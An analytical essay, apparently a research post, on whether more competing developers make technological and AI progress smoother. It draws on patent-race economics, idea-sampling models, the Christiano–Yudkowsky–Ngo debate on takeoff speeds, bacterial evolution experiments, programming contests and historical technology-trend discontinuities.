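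Neither model lets a firm build up a lead, because past research has no effect on a firm's present chance of discovery. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that the contest therefore isn't really a race. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) surveys later models, including some in which discovery is certain once a firm's accumulated research passes a threshold. A firm far enough ahead is then sure to win, and its rivals may as well give up. New competitors that start too far behind don't change the leader's pace, so a field like this could have twenty developers but only one that affects when the discovery is made.

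This result depends on discovery being certain. When discovery involves luck, a follower can catch up or overtake. In some simulations that Gilbert describes, the follower spends more than the leader, because the leader can rely on knowledge it already has. Estimating how much the twentieth developer adds would require knowing how far experience carries over and how much discovery still depends on luck.

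Competition can also affect whether a developer wants to make an improvement it knows about. Gilbert explains a 1962 argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A monopolist that invents a better process loses the profits from its old one, so it gains only the difference, while a competitive firm with no such profits gains the full amount. For example, if the old process earns a monopolist 100 and the new one would earn 130, the monopolist gains 30 by switching. An outsider would gain 130, provided the new process is so much better that the old one no longer limits its price. A lone developer may therefore leave a backlog of improvements that it could easily make.

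This argument has implications for the size of steps. In a model that allows for luck in discovery, a monopolist invests less than its challenger in innovations large enough to make its old technology irrelevant. Large advances should then come disproportionately from challengers, and a field without challengers may have to wait longer for them. For smaller improvements, a monopolist may instead outspend a newcomer to avoid having a competitor. Arrow assumes a monopolist that faces no such threat, so his argument is weaker where newcomers can easily enter.

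### Rivals that look in the same places

The effective number of searchers depends on how similar their projects are, and competition itself may make them similar. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two research units that each choose from a range of projects. The more similar their projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and whoever produces it takes the whole reward.

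In a large class of cases, the two rivals choose projects that are too similar. When one rival moves to a less popular approach, it increases the chance that at least one of them will succeed. If each project has a 50% chance of success, two independent projects give society a 75% chance of at least one success, but two perfectly correlated ones give it only 50%. Part of this benefit comes from cases in which the less popular approach fails and the other succeeds. The rival that chose the less popular approach earns nothing in those cases, so it has too little reason to pay the extra cost.

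In terms of the backlog model, winner-takes-all competition raises c. It can still be better than one searcher, but it wastes some of the benefit of having two. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches a related result with a probability model. Some duplication is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but competing firms may duplicate too much, and too many firms may enter.

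Dasgupta and Maskin's result also complicates the usual worry about mergers, because a merger that kept both units running could make their projects less alike. In their model, a single owner of both units would make the efficient choice if it received the full social benefit. But a real owner receives only part of that benefit and might close one unit to save money. The model can't show which outcome is more likely, because it fixes the number of units at two.

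The same paper gives a reason to expect that competition will make progress less smooth. With winner-takes-all rewards, firms often choose projects that are too risky, because a very bad result is no worse for a firm than a slightly bad one, while a very good result wins. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, one firm's result is between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. Its rival can choose the same range or one from 3 to 6, which has the same average.

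The riskier choice raises the rival's expected reward from about 2.33 to 2.61, a gain of 0.28. Society gains only 0.22, because the other firm loses about 0.06. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25, the rival would choose it even though society would be better off without it. The riskier project also raises the best possible result from 5 to 6. Competitors can thus shrink the backlog while choosing projects whose individual results are more uneven. This requires very good results to be reasonably likely, as they are in the example but not for every kind of project.

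### Drawing ideas from a distribution

The most useful published model for separating speed from step size treats research as repeated drawing from a fixed pool of possible ideas. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used it to explain why US patent numbers and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold.

An earlier version, Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, sets out the mechanism in detail. Researchers draw ideas for improving particular products, and an idea counts only if it beats every previous one for the same product. The second idea has a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third one in three, and the hundredth one in a hundred. The expected number of records after I ideas is therefore

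1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/I

This sum grows very slowly. A hundred ideas produce about five records on average, and ten thousand produce only about ten. For records to come at a constant rate, the total amount of research ever done has to grow by a constant percentage each year.

How much each record improves on the last depends on the distribution of ideas. Kortum used a Pareto distribution, in which very good ideas are rare but not vanishingly so. It is the only distribution for which the percentage improvement doesn't depend on how advanced the product already is. The chance that a new record beats the old one by a factor of at least y is

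y^(−1/λ)

where λ (lambda) measures how common very good ideas are. Kortum wrote that econometric estimates of λ are generally below 0.1. At 0.1, only about one record in a thousand at least doubles a product's quality, while at 0.5, one in four would.

λ is the lumpiness of the 2021 thread in mathematical form, and the number of researchers has no effect on it. More researchers find records sooner, but the records are just as large in percentage terms. This supports the critic's suspicion that a bigger crowd means faster progress without smaller steps.

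Measured in years of progress, however, the size of the steps depends on how fast research effort grows. A sixfold rise in forty years is about 4.6% a year. If the accumulated stock of research grew at that rate, each product would get a new record about every 22 years, and an average record would equal about 22 years of progress. If the stock grew by half every year, a record would come about every two and a half years and would equal about that much progress. Permanently doubling the number of researchers would eventually add about 0.7 of a record per product, after which records would come no more often than before.

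Kortum's model doesn't allow new discoveries to improve the pool of ideas. It also doesn't allow researchers to choose which product to work on, so they can't concentrate on neglected ones. Each product improves in jumps, but productivity for the whole economy rises smoothly because these random steps average out across a huge number of products.

Still, the model helps explain why Christiano made an exception for very rapid increases in spending. If the world spends ten times as much on research in one year as in all previous years, the accumulated stock grows elevenfold. The expected number of new records per product in that year is about 2.4, the natural logarithm of 11. For a product that used to get one record every 22 years, those 2.4 records amount to more than fifty years of progress. Doubling the stock in one year would give the same product about 15 years of progress, but it would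 cause no jump in a field where the stock was already doubling every year.

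## Evolution as a single optimizer

Kortum, Loury and the other economists who modeled research assumed that searchers want the improvement they might find. Christiano's explanation of human evolution is about a case where he thinks nothing was looking for the improvement.

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, which is recent given that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years. Humans have since spread over the planet and built nuclear power stations, while chimpanzees still forage in African forests. People who expect a sudden takeoff see this divergence as a precedent. Christiano calls it the best argument on their side, though he thinks the analogy is weak.

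His explanation in *Takeoff speeds* is that evolution gradually improves the traits it selects for, but other traits can change very quickly. Being able to do science or add to the knowledge of earlier generations would do little to help a chimpanzee leave more offspring, so selection did little to improve those abilities. Simple changes that would have improved them a great deal may therefore have remained available for a long time. Once the abilities did help individuals leave more offspring, selection acted on them and they improved quickly.

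Evolution also can't favor a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. The trait spreads only if it helps the animal's own young. Selection acts mainly on individuals, but the benefits of shared knowledge go mostly to groups, and an animal that teaches its neighbors something useful gets almost nothing in return. Christiano therefore regards the success of human groups as almost an accidental by-product of the smaller individual benefits that selection was acting on.

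AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful from the start. Christiano concluded that an AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development would look nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018. If so, there is no long stretch of nearly useless AI just before powerful AI. This argument does not depend on the number of competitors.

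### Lumps in the space of possible minds

Yudkowsky draws a different conclusion from the same history. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Natural selection can't have added very many genes since the two lineages separated, yet humans gained a vast range of abilities at once. Brains that had evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be capable of nuclear physics, though they had not been selected for it. He told Christiano that there must therefore be places in the space of possible minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

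This claim is about lumpiness, so it would hold for any searcher. Yudkowsky grants that the path should look at least somewhat different when people select for general ability directly. He also thinks that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did. But the claim implies that a developer could still find the lump.

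Christiano argues that the gap between chimpanzees and humans can't be very strong evidence for lumps, and the reason is a piece of probability theory. Let p be the probability, judged before looking at human evolution, that his explanation is true and would produce such a gap. Even if minds improve smoothly, people would then observe the gap with a probability of at least p. Observing it can therefore multiply the odds in favor of lumpy minds by no more than 1/p:

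odds afterwards ≤ odds beforehand ÷ p

Suppose someone starts out 20% confident that minds are lumpy, which is odds of one to four. The gap can raise that confidence to at most 33% if p is a half, or 71% if p is a tenth. Yudkowsky in effect answers that p is small, because theories that explain away a few awkward facts often deserve little confidence in advance. Neither of them gave a figure. Biologists could help by establishing when selection for culture became strong in human ancestors, and whether abilities rose at about the same time.

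Searching directly for intelligence may not make progress smoother either. *My thoughts on takeoff speeds* argues that if small evolutionary steps led to such large gains, the space of possible minds has places where a small change makes a mind much more capable, and a direct search might reach them sooner.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the jump to humans becoming able to teach one another on a large scale. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad rise in an AI's abilities.) In most species, the members of each generation take many billions of learning steps between them, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Only their genes carry anything forward, and these change very little from one generation to the next. Teaching let humans pass on what they had learned. AI developers never faced this loss in the same form, since they can train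 a new system on humanity's accumulated writing and reuse the methods behind the old one. This is a good reason not to expect the same jump from the same cause, though AI may have some other bottleneck that nobody has identified.

### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo divided Christiano's explanation into two questions and put rough probabilities on them:

- Are there simple changes to chimpanzees, or other animals, that would make them much better at accumulating culture? Ngo gave this 50%.
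- Will humans continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs? He gave this 30%.

He used "a simple change" to mean roughly one that 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce, which is far less time than separates humans from chimpanzees.

Ngo was uncertain about chimpanzees because no other animal has anything close to human language, not even parrots, which can form words. He gave a 45% chance that the main reason is a lack of direct selection for cultural skills, which fits Christiano's explanation. He gave a 40% chance that the main reason is that such skills are of little use to an animal that isn't already clever and sociable, and a 15% chance that it is that they are too complicated for such an animal to acquire. In either of the last two cases, an AI developer who cared only about usefulness might still see a sudden rise.

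The case for a sudden rise in the usefulness of culture relies partly on experiments about copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability f, the skill passes along a chain of about 1/(1 − f) learners before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%, so a small improvement in memory or attention could make culture far more valuable. A commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others, such as catching a fish compared with building a house, so the total number of skills a species can pass on might rise gradually even if each one becomes teachable abruptly. Ngo thought this was a good point but expected accuracy to matter more where skills build on one another.

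Shah objected to treating the absence of culture in other animals as a failure of evolution's search, since evolution wasn't selecting for culture. He compared evolution to a student who learns a lot of physics and then picks up abstract algebra quickly because of the practice. The student's ability in algebra jumps, but it would be odd to blame this on poor methods of learning algebra, since the student had been learning physics. In Shah's view, even a search as crude as evolution would improve AI gradually if it kept selecting for usefulness. He also found it strange to expect more jumps from worse searchers, because a deep insight can cause a jump, as it did with nuclear weapons.

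Ngo replied that culture is eventually very good for fitness, so one can equally well describe evolution as selecting for fitness badly. Shah agreed that this description isn't wrong but thought it unhelpful for prediction. As a concrete case, Ngo imagined breeding monkeys by always choosing the ones that had progressed furthest towards a technological civilization. Shah expected that path to be much more gradual than the human one, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be similar.

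To support his 30% figure, Ngo pointed out that researchers can want a useful AI and still ignore the method that would produce it. They largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple neural networks. Developers may also be unable to specify what they want. If they train a system on the tasks that are easiest to measure and hope that broader abilities will follow, those abilities are a side effect of training, much as science was a side effect of evolution.

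This seems the best answer to Shah, because it doesn't require developers to be foolish. Christiano replied that it may happen inside a single training run but not to the research community as a whole, which can see what works and change its methods. Ngo agreed that this was plausible for the past but expected the problem to get worse as AI systems became more general.

Missing a good idea for years can also make its eventual effect larger. Ngo asked whether ideas and computing power are substitutes, so that more of one makes the other less important, or complements, so that each makes the other more valuable. If they are substitutes, steady growth in computing power keeps progress smooth even when ideas arrive irregularly. If they are complements, an idea that arrives ten years late has a larger effect because computing power has grown in the meantime. Ngo guessed, with little confidence,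 that in AI the two had gone from being substitutes to being complements.

He also gave a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in evolution. People can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so an AI with large gaps in its abilities can still be worth paying for, whereas an animal with comparable gaps would die.

One reader argued that a "no" to either question supports Yudkowsky, which would make the chance that Christiano is wrong 1 − (0.5 × 0.3), or 85%. This calculation assumes the two answers are independent, but Ngo said they are closely tied, because very clever developers might find a gradual path even through a jagged landscape. Other readers thought a "yes" to the question about chimpanzees would support a sudden takeoff, because it would mean simple changes can have huge effects. Ngo's probabilities are hard to use because careful readers disagree about which answer favors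 which side.

### Three meanings of "single"

Calling evolution a single optimizer could mean that it improves things by one criterion, that it has no foresight, or that it consists of few independent searches. Christiano's explanation depends on the single criterion and the lack of foresight. It doesn't require few searches, and would fail if it did, because evolution has an enormous number.

If the ancestors of humans numbered 100,000 at any time and a generation took 25 years, about 24 billion of them would have lived over six million years, each with a slightly different set of genes. They competed with one another and with other species. Thousands of other mammal species were evolving at the same time, and none of them built a technological civilization. Close relatives share most of their genes, so the effective number of searchers was much lower than the number of animals, but it was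 still far higher than the number of separate lines of development in any industry.

Evolution is therefore a poor example of what happens without competition, because most of the differences between evolution and industry would remain if the industry had only one firm. A monopolist that sells AI to paying customers has a reason to make it useful. It can also plan ahead, perhaps further than firms in a race, because it can wait longer for returns. Arrow's monopolist may be slow to make an improvement it knows about, but unlike evolution, it knows what it is looking for.

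The number of developers can still matter if they have different aims. If one laboratory concentrates on conversation, another on programming and a third on mathematics, an ability that two of them neglect may be the main target of the other. The whole field is then less likely to suddenly start pursuing an ability it had always ignored. Species also have different ways of life, but none of these rewarded doing science. Having many developers with different aims therefore helps only if one of those aims is close to the neglected ability.

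### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists can repeat the evolution of bacteria, though they can't breed monkeys towards civilization. In the late 1980s, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, from the same ancestral strain. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over six to seven generations before the food runs out. According to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, every population was still adapting after 61,500 generations, though biologists might once have predicted that the bacteria would reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand.

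The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. The liquid also contains much more citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. Any bacterium that could eat the citrate would have much more food.

*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that one population had evolved the ability to use citrate by generation 31,500, and that its numbers then rose several-fold. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) noted that this took 15 years, and that after 30 years it had still happened in only one of the twelve populations. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* (Leiby, Harcombe and Marx, 2012) found that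 three other lineages had come to need citrate to grow best on glucose, because it helped them obtain iron.

Lenski's team had frozen samples during the experiment, so Blount and colleagues could restart evolution from different points. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples evolved the ability significantly more often. Some mutation before generation 20,000 had evidently made it more likely to evolve. Biologists call this historical contingency, which *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* defines as a mutation's benefit depending significantly on earlier beneficial mutations. Trillions of additional ancestral cells had not evolved the ability because it took more than one mutation.

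The result is evidence against Christiano's rule that evolution moves gradually on what it selects for. Selection in the flasks favored leaving more descendants, and the ability to use citrate suddenly helped bacteria do that. The result fits better with his argument that a worse version comes first. The earliest citrate users were weak, and further mutations had to improve them before the population expanded. But this took only about 1,500 generations, or less than eight months, after a wait of more than a decade.

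Citrate use evolves much faster when it is selected for directly. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid evolution of citrate utilization by Escherichia coli by direct selection requires citT and dctA*, gave the bacteria citrate with little or no other food. They obtained 46 independent strains that could live on it. The first necessary mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations, and mutations that improved citrate use appeared within 100. They concluded that the rarity of citrate use in Lenski's experiment was an artifact of the experiment's conditions.

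This is the closest thing to a test of the disagreement between Ngo and Shah, and it favors Shah. Bacteria took 31,000 generations to evolve citrate use when they could manage without it, but perhaps a hundred when their survival depended on it. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since starving bacteria divide slowly and may take weeks to go through a few generations. Citrate use also required only switching on existing machinery in a new situation, a much smaller change than the evolution of human intelligence.

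To explain the delay, Leon and colleagues argue that the innovation depended on a lineage keeping its potential until competition subsided. Early in the experiment, many mutations quickly improved growth on glucose, and cells with one of these mutations would presumably have outcompeted a cell with a weak ability to use citrate. Intense competition for small gains thus helped to postpone a large one. Developers racing for this year's benchmark results could abandon a promising method for a similar reason. However, investors can fund a weak method because they expect it to improve, whereas selection in a flask cannot favor a weak trait for its future potential.

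### Large populations and small ones

Population genetics offers some support for the idea that more searchers make progress smoother. *Beneficial mutation–selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection* (Desai and Fisher, 2007) models a population of N asexual organisms. Each organism has a probability U per generation of acquiring a beneficial mutation, and every beneficial mutation raises the organism's growth rate by the same amount, s.

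Most new mutations die out by chance before they can spread, even beneficial ones. One survives this stage about every 1/(NUs) generations and then needs roughly ln(Ns)/s generations to take over the population. If the wait is much longer than the takeover, the population adapts in separate steps, with long pauses between them. This happens when

N × U × ln(Ns) is much less than 1

When the same quantity is much greater than 1, new mutations arrive while earlier ones are still spreading, and average fitness rises almost continuously. For example, with s at 1% and U at one in 100,000, the model gives approximately:

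| Population | Wait for a surviving mutation | Time to take over | Time for average fitness to rise 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 generations | 230 generations | 10,000 generations |
| 10 million | 1 generation | 1,150 generations | 300 generations |

The larger population adapts much more smoothly. It has 10,000 times as many members but adapts only about 34 times as fast. A surviving mutation arises in every generation, but only about one in 300 contributes to lasting progress. The rest are in lineages that lose to better ones, and without sex, mutations from different lineages can't be combined. Researchers can combine ideas from different laboratories, so a smaller share of their useful ideas should go to waste.

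The smoothness is also mostly in the population's average fitness. The fittest organism still improves by 1% at a time in both the large and the small population. Technological records track the best performer, so they correspond more closely to the fittest organism than to the average.

The model also assumes that all mutations are the same size, which affects the result. *The fate of competing beneficial mutations in an asexual population* (Gerrish and Lenski, 1998) lets their sizes vary and finds that the mutations that take over in larger populations bring larger gains, because smaller ones lose to rivals before they finish spreading. A bigger population can therefore make average fitness rise more steadily while also making each successful mutation a larger step.

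### Dividing the same population

In these models, a larger population means both more searchers and more total effort. Biologists can separate the two by dividing a population of fixed size into groups that rarely mix. This is closer to splitting a research budget among many independent developers instead of giving it all to one.

Kryazhimskiy, Rice and Desai (2012), in *Population subdivision and adaptation in asexual populations of Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, compared 976 yeast populations divided to different degrees. Division consistently slowed adaptation. On average, even the fittest groups in the divided populations were no fitter than the undivided populations. A good mutation could spread quickly through a well-mixed population, and later mutations could build on it, whereas many groups in a divided population went without it.

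Nahum and colleagues (2015) got a different result with *E. coli*, in *A tortoise–hare pattern seen in adapting structured and unstructured populations suggests a rugged fitness landscape in bacteria*. They restricted migration between groups in some populations and allowed it freely in others. The restricted populations adapted more slowly at first but later overtook the others.

Nahum and colleagues explain this by the shape of the fitness landscape. If the landscape has several peaks, the first successful lineage can take over a well-mixed population and leave it stuck on a low peak, while separate groups have time to find higher ones. If there is only one peak, every upward path leads to it, so separation only causes delay. The yeast may have had little to gain from exploring other paths, at least during that experiment.

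Neither team measured jumps, so the two experiments are evidence about how fast a divided search goes and how far it gets. Which experiment better fits AI depends on whether improvements can be added in almost any order or whether early decisions rule out better designs later, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Unlike the cells in either experiment, a developer that falls behind can read a rival's paper, adopt the method and keep its own best ideas. This reduces the disadvantage of staying separate, but if all developers adopt the same method, they also lose the variety that eventually helped Nahum's divided populations.

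## Programming contests and long-run technology records

Researchers can count the competitors in a programming contest and see every attempt, which they can't do in most industries. MathWorks, which makes the MATLAB programming language, ran contests in which anyone could copy anyone else. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 19 of these contests, held between 1998 and 2012. The contests lasted a week each and averaged 120 participants and about 2,400 entries.

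The contest problems were too hard for any program to solve exactly in the time available, so a better approximation was always possible. As soon as an entry was scored, anyone could read its code and submit a modified version. The winner got little more than prestige and perhaps a T-shirt.

### Tweaks and leaps

To measure how far each entry departed from the current leader, Miu and colleagues compared their lines of code:

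similarity = 2 × (lines in common) ÷ (total lines in both entries)

Two entries of 100 lines each that share 90 lines have a similarity of 0.9. Miu and colleagues called an entry a "tweak" if it closely resembled the leader and a "leap" if it shared little with the leader. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, depending on the cutoffs used, and by 16 to one among entries that took the lead. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead.

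But successful leaps improved the best score by about 11 times as much as successful tweaks did, on average. Sixteen tweaks and one leap add up to 16 × 0.0003 + 0.0033 on Miu and colleagues' normalized scale, so leaps made up about 6% of these successes but about 40% of the progress. The gains from leaps also had a standard deviation five times their average, so a few leaps probably account for most of that 40%.

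A leap here means a large change in the code, which was only weakly correlated with a jump in performance among entries that took the lead. Still, Miu and colleagues saw long periods of little progress in the scores, broken by large jumps that came with distinctive new ideas. Progress was uneven even with a hundred or so people working on the same problem with full access to one another's work.

One likely reason is that they were mostly working on the same solution. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the current leader, and the variety of code fell as each contest went on. From 2004, participants could see only their own code for the first two days, and most pairs of entries from those days had little in common. The rules changed how differently people searched without changing the number of participants. In terms of the backlog model, sharing code raised the correlation between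 searchers and so reduced their effective number.

Sharing also had large benefits. On average, the best final entry scored 40 times better than the first one, and successful entries contained code first written by 19 contestants. Without copying, the field might have kept more variety but made less progress. Miu and colleagues warn that a population of copiers can settle on an inferior solution, because people neglect a new idea that doesn't take the lead immediately. A company with money can keep working on such an idea for years, but a contestant with a few days left can't.

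The contests offer limited evidence on whether more competitors make progress smoother. Participation ranged from 63 to 202 people per contest, but Miu and colleagues compared entries within contests and did not test whether contests with more participants had fewer jumps. Their follow-up, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020), examines differences between individuals instead. It attributes most of the progress to pragmatists who switched between copying and innovating, rather than to habitual copiers or pure innovators.

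### Adding rivals on TopCoder

The contest platform TopCoder provides a better test of the effect of the number of competitors. It divided each contest's entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20, gave every room the same three problems and 75 minutes, and ranked people within their room. Some rooms ended up smaller than others, partly because some registrants didn't turn up. Registrants didn't know the problems or their rivals beforehand, so their absence was close to random. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) could therefore compare how rooms of different sizes did on the same problem, using 9,661 such results across 645 problems.

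Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room, typically 283, by about five points. Going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower it by about 25 points, or 9%. Boudreau and colleagues interpret this as people being discouraged by their smaller chance of winning. The effect resembles Loury's patent race, in which each firm invests less as the number of firms grows.

The best score in a room fell less than the other scores as rooms got larger, because a larger room is more likely to contain somebody with an exceptional solution. How much this helps depends on the problem. If each person has an 80% chance of solving it, somebody in a room of 15 will almost certainly succeed, so five more people add almost nothing. If each person has only a 2% chance, the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 26% with 15 people to 33% with 20.

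Boudreau and colleagues found this pattern in the contests. They measured a problem's uncertainty by how many areas of knowledge it combined. One routine problem, a standard piece of mathematics, asked how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table. Of the submissions, 82% were correct. A more uncertain problem, about basketball strategy, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 66 submitted a solution, and 47 of those passed. When a room got bigger, the loss of effort outweighed the wider search for routine problems, but the wider search mattered more for uncertain problems and their best score rose.

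*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theory in which every contestant puts in less effort as the field grows. Some experts may instead work harder, because a larger field raises the score they need to win. On TopCoder, though, high scores fell by more points than low ones as rooms grew, so any such effect there was probably weak.

The results for uncertain problems support part of the case for smooth progress. When nobody knows which approach will work, a larger group of independent searchers is more likely to find a good one soon, so it should leave a smaller backlog. But every TopCoder problem was new to the contestants and took them just over an hour, so there was no earlier trend against which to measure a jump. Nearly all the rooms also had 15 to 20 people, so the results are weak evidence about the difference between having five developers and having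 two.

### Jumps over centuries

Long-run records do have earlier trends. AI Impacts assembled 38 of them from about 21 areas of technology, ranging from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. Twenty of the trends contained a jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. Many of these were departures from trends too sparse or irregular to extrapolate with any confidence. If we count only the robust jumps of more than a century, there were ten events:

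| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
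| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Only 1.4% of new data points were robust jumps of more than a century, but on average they accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history*, her summary of the project for AI Impacts, that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

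Two of the ten look like gains that nobody had pursued because hardly anyone wanted them. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile, but it was inaccurate and its barrel wore out quickly. Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a ship that large was a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Both cases fit the claim that progress on neglected measures can jump, but they also suggest that many such jumps don't matter much.

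The transatlantic telegraph was valuable, but few people were pursuing it. One businessman, Cyrus Field, led all five attempts to lay a cable across the Atlantic and had to keep raising money from a public that had lost confidence. More competitors might have produced a working cable years earlier, but they would hardly have made the jump in progress smaller, because a cable can't carry messages across the ocean until it spans the whole distance.

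The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic fits the claim less well. A newspaper had offered a large prize, several teams were preparing to fly, and passenger liners had been getting faster for about eighty years. Yet the winning crew crossed at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace's explanation is that aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster, but could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles, so more than a decade of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once.

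A missile makes the threshold even sharper, because a missile without power for most of its flight can't travel far unless it travels fast. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the lowest launch speed that carries it a distance R gives a speed over the ground of

√(gR ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this is about 6,900 knots, while the fastest transport aircraft in AI Impacts' earlier records flew at 288. So the first missile to cross the ocean had to break the record by an enormous margin, however many countries were trying to build one. Anyone watching the range of rockets could have seen the jump coming, as Christiano would expect, but it would still have been a jump.

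Superconductor researchers resemble Gwern's horse breeders. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 two researchers found it near that limit in an unexpected material, a ceramic containing oxygen. Others then searched similar materials, and within two years the record, which had previously risen by 0.41 kelvin a year, reached about 125 kelvin. Most researchers had presumably missed the better materials because they shared a belief about where to look.

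By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconducting temperatures, for example, rose by 5.7 kelvin a year under the new trend. In the backlog model, a field returns to its earlier speed once it has used up its backlog, so these changes suggest that many jumps came from new approaches that made further improvements possible, and not just from old improvements that nobody had bothered to make.

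### The missing variable

AI Impacts classified its trends by whether they concerned a technical quantity, a product, an industry or society, and by how closely they matched the purpose of the work. Neither classification includes the number of developers or their spending, so the dataset provides no direct statistical test of whether having more competing developers predicts smoother progress. Grace's list of open questions includes a closely related one, whether trends jump less often when more effort goes directly into improving them.

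The nearest substitute is the classification by purpose. AI Impacts calls a measure a "feature" if it is desirable but isn't the main point of the work, such as the size of a ship. It calls a measure a "performance proxy" if it roughly captures the main point, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. Developers presumably put more effort into the main point. If effort makes progress smooth, features should have more jumps, and they do:

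| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of over 10 years | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

This is some evidence that effort matters, but I would not put much weight on it because the figures include jumps that weren't robust. Features are also easier to measure than performance, so researchers can detect more of the jumps in features.

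The trends aren't independent either. Four of the 38 concern tall structures and mostly record the same famous buildings, with five to eight jumps each. Two more concern the size of British warships, with 11 jumps and six. Together, these six trends account for between 37 and 49 of the survey's 88 jumps. The warship jumps disappear if one draws the earlier trend as a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. On that curve, even the *Great Eastern* is only 11 or 13 years early.

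Even if features do jump more, the result is about effort, not the number of developers. A single shipbuilder that cares about cargo and not size would neglect size, and so would fifty shipbuilders with the same priorities.

### One part or the whole engine

How progress in jet engines looks depends heavily on what one measures. Bonaccorsi, Giuri and Pierotti (2001), in *Discontinuities, Convergence and Survival of Inefficient Trajectories in Technical Progress*, collected data on 114 versions of commercial jet engines up to 1997. They tracked four parameters: fuel consumption, the pressure the engine produces, thrust relative to weight, and bypass ratio, which is the amount of air flowing around the engine's core relative to the amount flowing through it. They then combined the four into one efficiency score, where 1 represents the best combinations in the sample.

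The individual parameters changed in large, sudden jumps, while the combined score rose much more evenly. This is partly because combining parameters reduces the effect of a jump in any one of them. If overall performance were the geometric mean of four parameters, doubling only one would raise it by 19%. Engineers also face trade-offs, since a higher bypass ratio saves fuel but makes the engine heavier. An advance in one part may not help the whole engine much until the other parts improve too.

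Even after averaging, the combined score rose steeply three times, first from about 0.2 to between 0.4 and 0.5, then from 0.5 to 0.7, and finally to 1 with the very large engines of the 1990s. Only a few companies made these engines, and whenever one of them took the lead, the others caught up quickly. Bonaccorsi and colleagues had no engine industry with more manufacturers for comparison, so we can't tell from their data whether extra competitors would have made the three rises smaller.

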